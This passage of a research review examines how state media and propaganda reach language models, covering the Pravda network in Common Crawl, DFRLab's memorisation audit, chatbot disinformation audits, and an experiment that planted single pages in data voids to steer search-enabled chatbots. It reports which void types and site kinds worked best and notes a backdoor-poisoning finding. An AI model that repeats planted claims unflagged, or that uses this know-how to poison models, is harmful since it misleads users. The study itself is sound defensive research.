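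State media can be a large part of the web text in small languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, the highest share for any language in the dataset, and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. These outlets may not all give the same government's account, because the database also classes as controlled the US-funded Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur service has long reported critically on China.

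A high share of state media does not always indicate propaganda. State media supplied 6.8% of Māori pages and 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages, all from independent broadcasters.

None of these counts measures an effect on a model, but Li, Haider and colleagues tested live retrieval with 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to. In some tests, a model could retrieve articles only from the country associated with the question's language, which resembles a search in a language that one state's media dominates. Answers in different languages then disagreed more than when the model could retrieve articles from all the countries claiming the territory. The disagreement was greatest when the articles were in English, written for foreign readers. Retrieving state media also made answers less consistent with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and more consistent in 2.

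### From a web archive to the weights

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known campaign suspected of targeting language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project's estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly translate and republish material from other pro-Kremlin sources.

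*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined how much of this material Common Crawl had collected. Common Crawl's archives contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network helps crawlers by publishing a list of its pages. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to treat the site as more valuable.

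Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single archive, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. If 4% survived text extraction and filtering, as pages with comments did in Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 1,600 would reach the training corpus, spread across all the topics the network covers. That could still matter for a claim that no one else has written about.

Nobody knows yet whether a model has learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, but the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles appeared. DFRLab could still test for older propaganda by giving the model the opening of a text and checking whether it reproduced the rest.

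| Material | What Common Crawl had | Model's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No trace of the articles |
| Glassbridge, a network of pro-China news sites | Pages without article text | No trace of the articles |
| Chinese state television's press release about a documentary | Readable text | Almost word for word |

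Common Crawl couldn't save the articles on Glassbridge's sites because the sites load them with scripts, which the crawler doesn't run. It could save press releases on related sites because they were ordinary text. Which material could reach a model therefore depended on how the sites happened to be built.

The lack of any trace of Reliable Russian News is harder to explain. Meta may have filtered out its pages, or the model may have trained on each article too few times to memorise it. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed that reproducing a text is different from learning its claims, so the model could still have learned some of the site's claims. For the same reason, reproducing the RT article doesn't show what a chatbot built on the model would tell someone who asked about the laboratories.

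DFRLab argues that training data "has already been compromised" and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but that finding is for a backdoor activated by a trigger. The audit is good evidence that propaganda can get into a model's weights, but it did not measure a change in any default answer.

### Grooming or data voids

Most of the public debate about the Pravda network concerns chatbots that search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the claims, 48.2% identified them as disinformation and the rest were inconclusive.

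NewsGuard considers this the result of a deliberate strategy. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project had reached a similar view of the network's purpose a month earlier. People now call the tactic "LLM grooming". Meduza's headline mentions training data, but the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article is about data that chatbots retrieve.

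Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, used obscure prompts, and mixed up repeating a claim with flagging it as false. The Decoder's breakdown separately lists answers that identified disinformation, so the last objection is hard to assess without the classification rules.

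In their own test, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

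Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cite Pravda where reliable coverage is missing, not because anyone has groomed them. They reason that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of question. That doesn't follow if competing evidence matters, because planted text should then have the most effect on thinly covered questions, whether it reaches the model through training or search. Both explanations therefore predict that the chatbots will cite Pravda only on those questions.

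The grooming and data void explanations can both be true. Grooming refers to the publisher's intent and a data void to what else has been written, so the network could be trying to influence chatbots everywhere and succeeding only in the voids. Alyukov and colleagues reasonably argue against precise targeting, since the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

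In their figures, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from other websites, its weights or invention. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped to separate these explanations.

The evidence of intent is stronger for a different Russian operation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents include plans for sites resembling Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three sites for an Armenian project went online before the hosting company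 blocked them. The documents are evidence of the agency's intentions, but they don't establish any effect on chatbots.

Later audits have produced very different rates. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes the think tank Demos's study of claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

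| Audit | Models | Kind of question | Answers repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims spread by Pravda | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | Broad and narrow Kremlin claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Data voids | 70% and 71% |

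The audits used different models and definitions, so the table does not show that chatbots got worse over time. The choice of questions probably explains much of the range. GDI looked for subjects on which Kremlin-aligned sites had little competition and found by far the highest rate. The figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, and they cannot be used to calculate how much propaganda in training data it takes to change a model's answers.

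### A single page and five kinds of void

Guerra and colleagues tested the data-void explanation directly in an experiment with web-searching chatbots, using voids they had created. Each void had only one page, so their 31% success rate came from filling gaps, not from volume. When a page appeared in an answer, the chatbot nearly always cited it.

The website's standing made the biggest difference. Across the three chatbots combined, pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers, pages on new sites submitted to Google appeared in 29%, and pages on new sites left for search engines to find appeared in none. Adding statistics, citations and other features that are supposed to attract chatbots had no detectable effect.

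Most answers that used or cited a page (73%) gave no warning about it. Sceptical questions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce how often the page appeared.

Guerra and colleagues based their data voids on the five types that Golebiewski and boyd described for search engines. The last column compares the odds that a page appeared against the average across types.

| Type of void | How it arises | Invented example | Odds compared with average |
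|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search before reliable reports exist | Small aircraft at an air show are always red | 3.6 times |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase and defines it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 1.2 times |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions" as a claim to emotional security | 1.1 times |
| Fragmented concepts | A different name leads to different pages | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 0.7 times |
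| Problematic queries | A question presupposes a conspiracy | Governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside | 0.3 times |

Only the results for breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that chatbots may favour recent pages and treat loaded questions with more caution, but did not test either explanation.

A single page may be enough to influence an answer that depends on search, but publishing millions of articles makes it more likely that one will match a user's obscure question. This could explain how the Pravda network gets cited on narrow subjects without anyone choosing them in advance.

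The types of data void would probably rank differently for training. Breaking-news voids usually close before developers train the next model, so coined terms would be the better target. But a single page about a coined term would fall far short of Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold.
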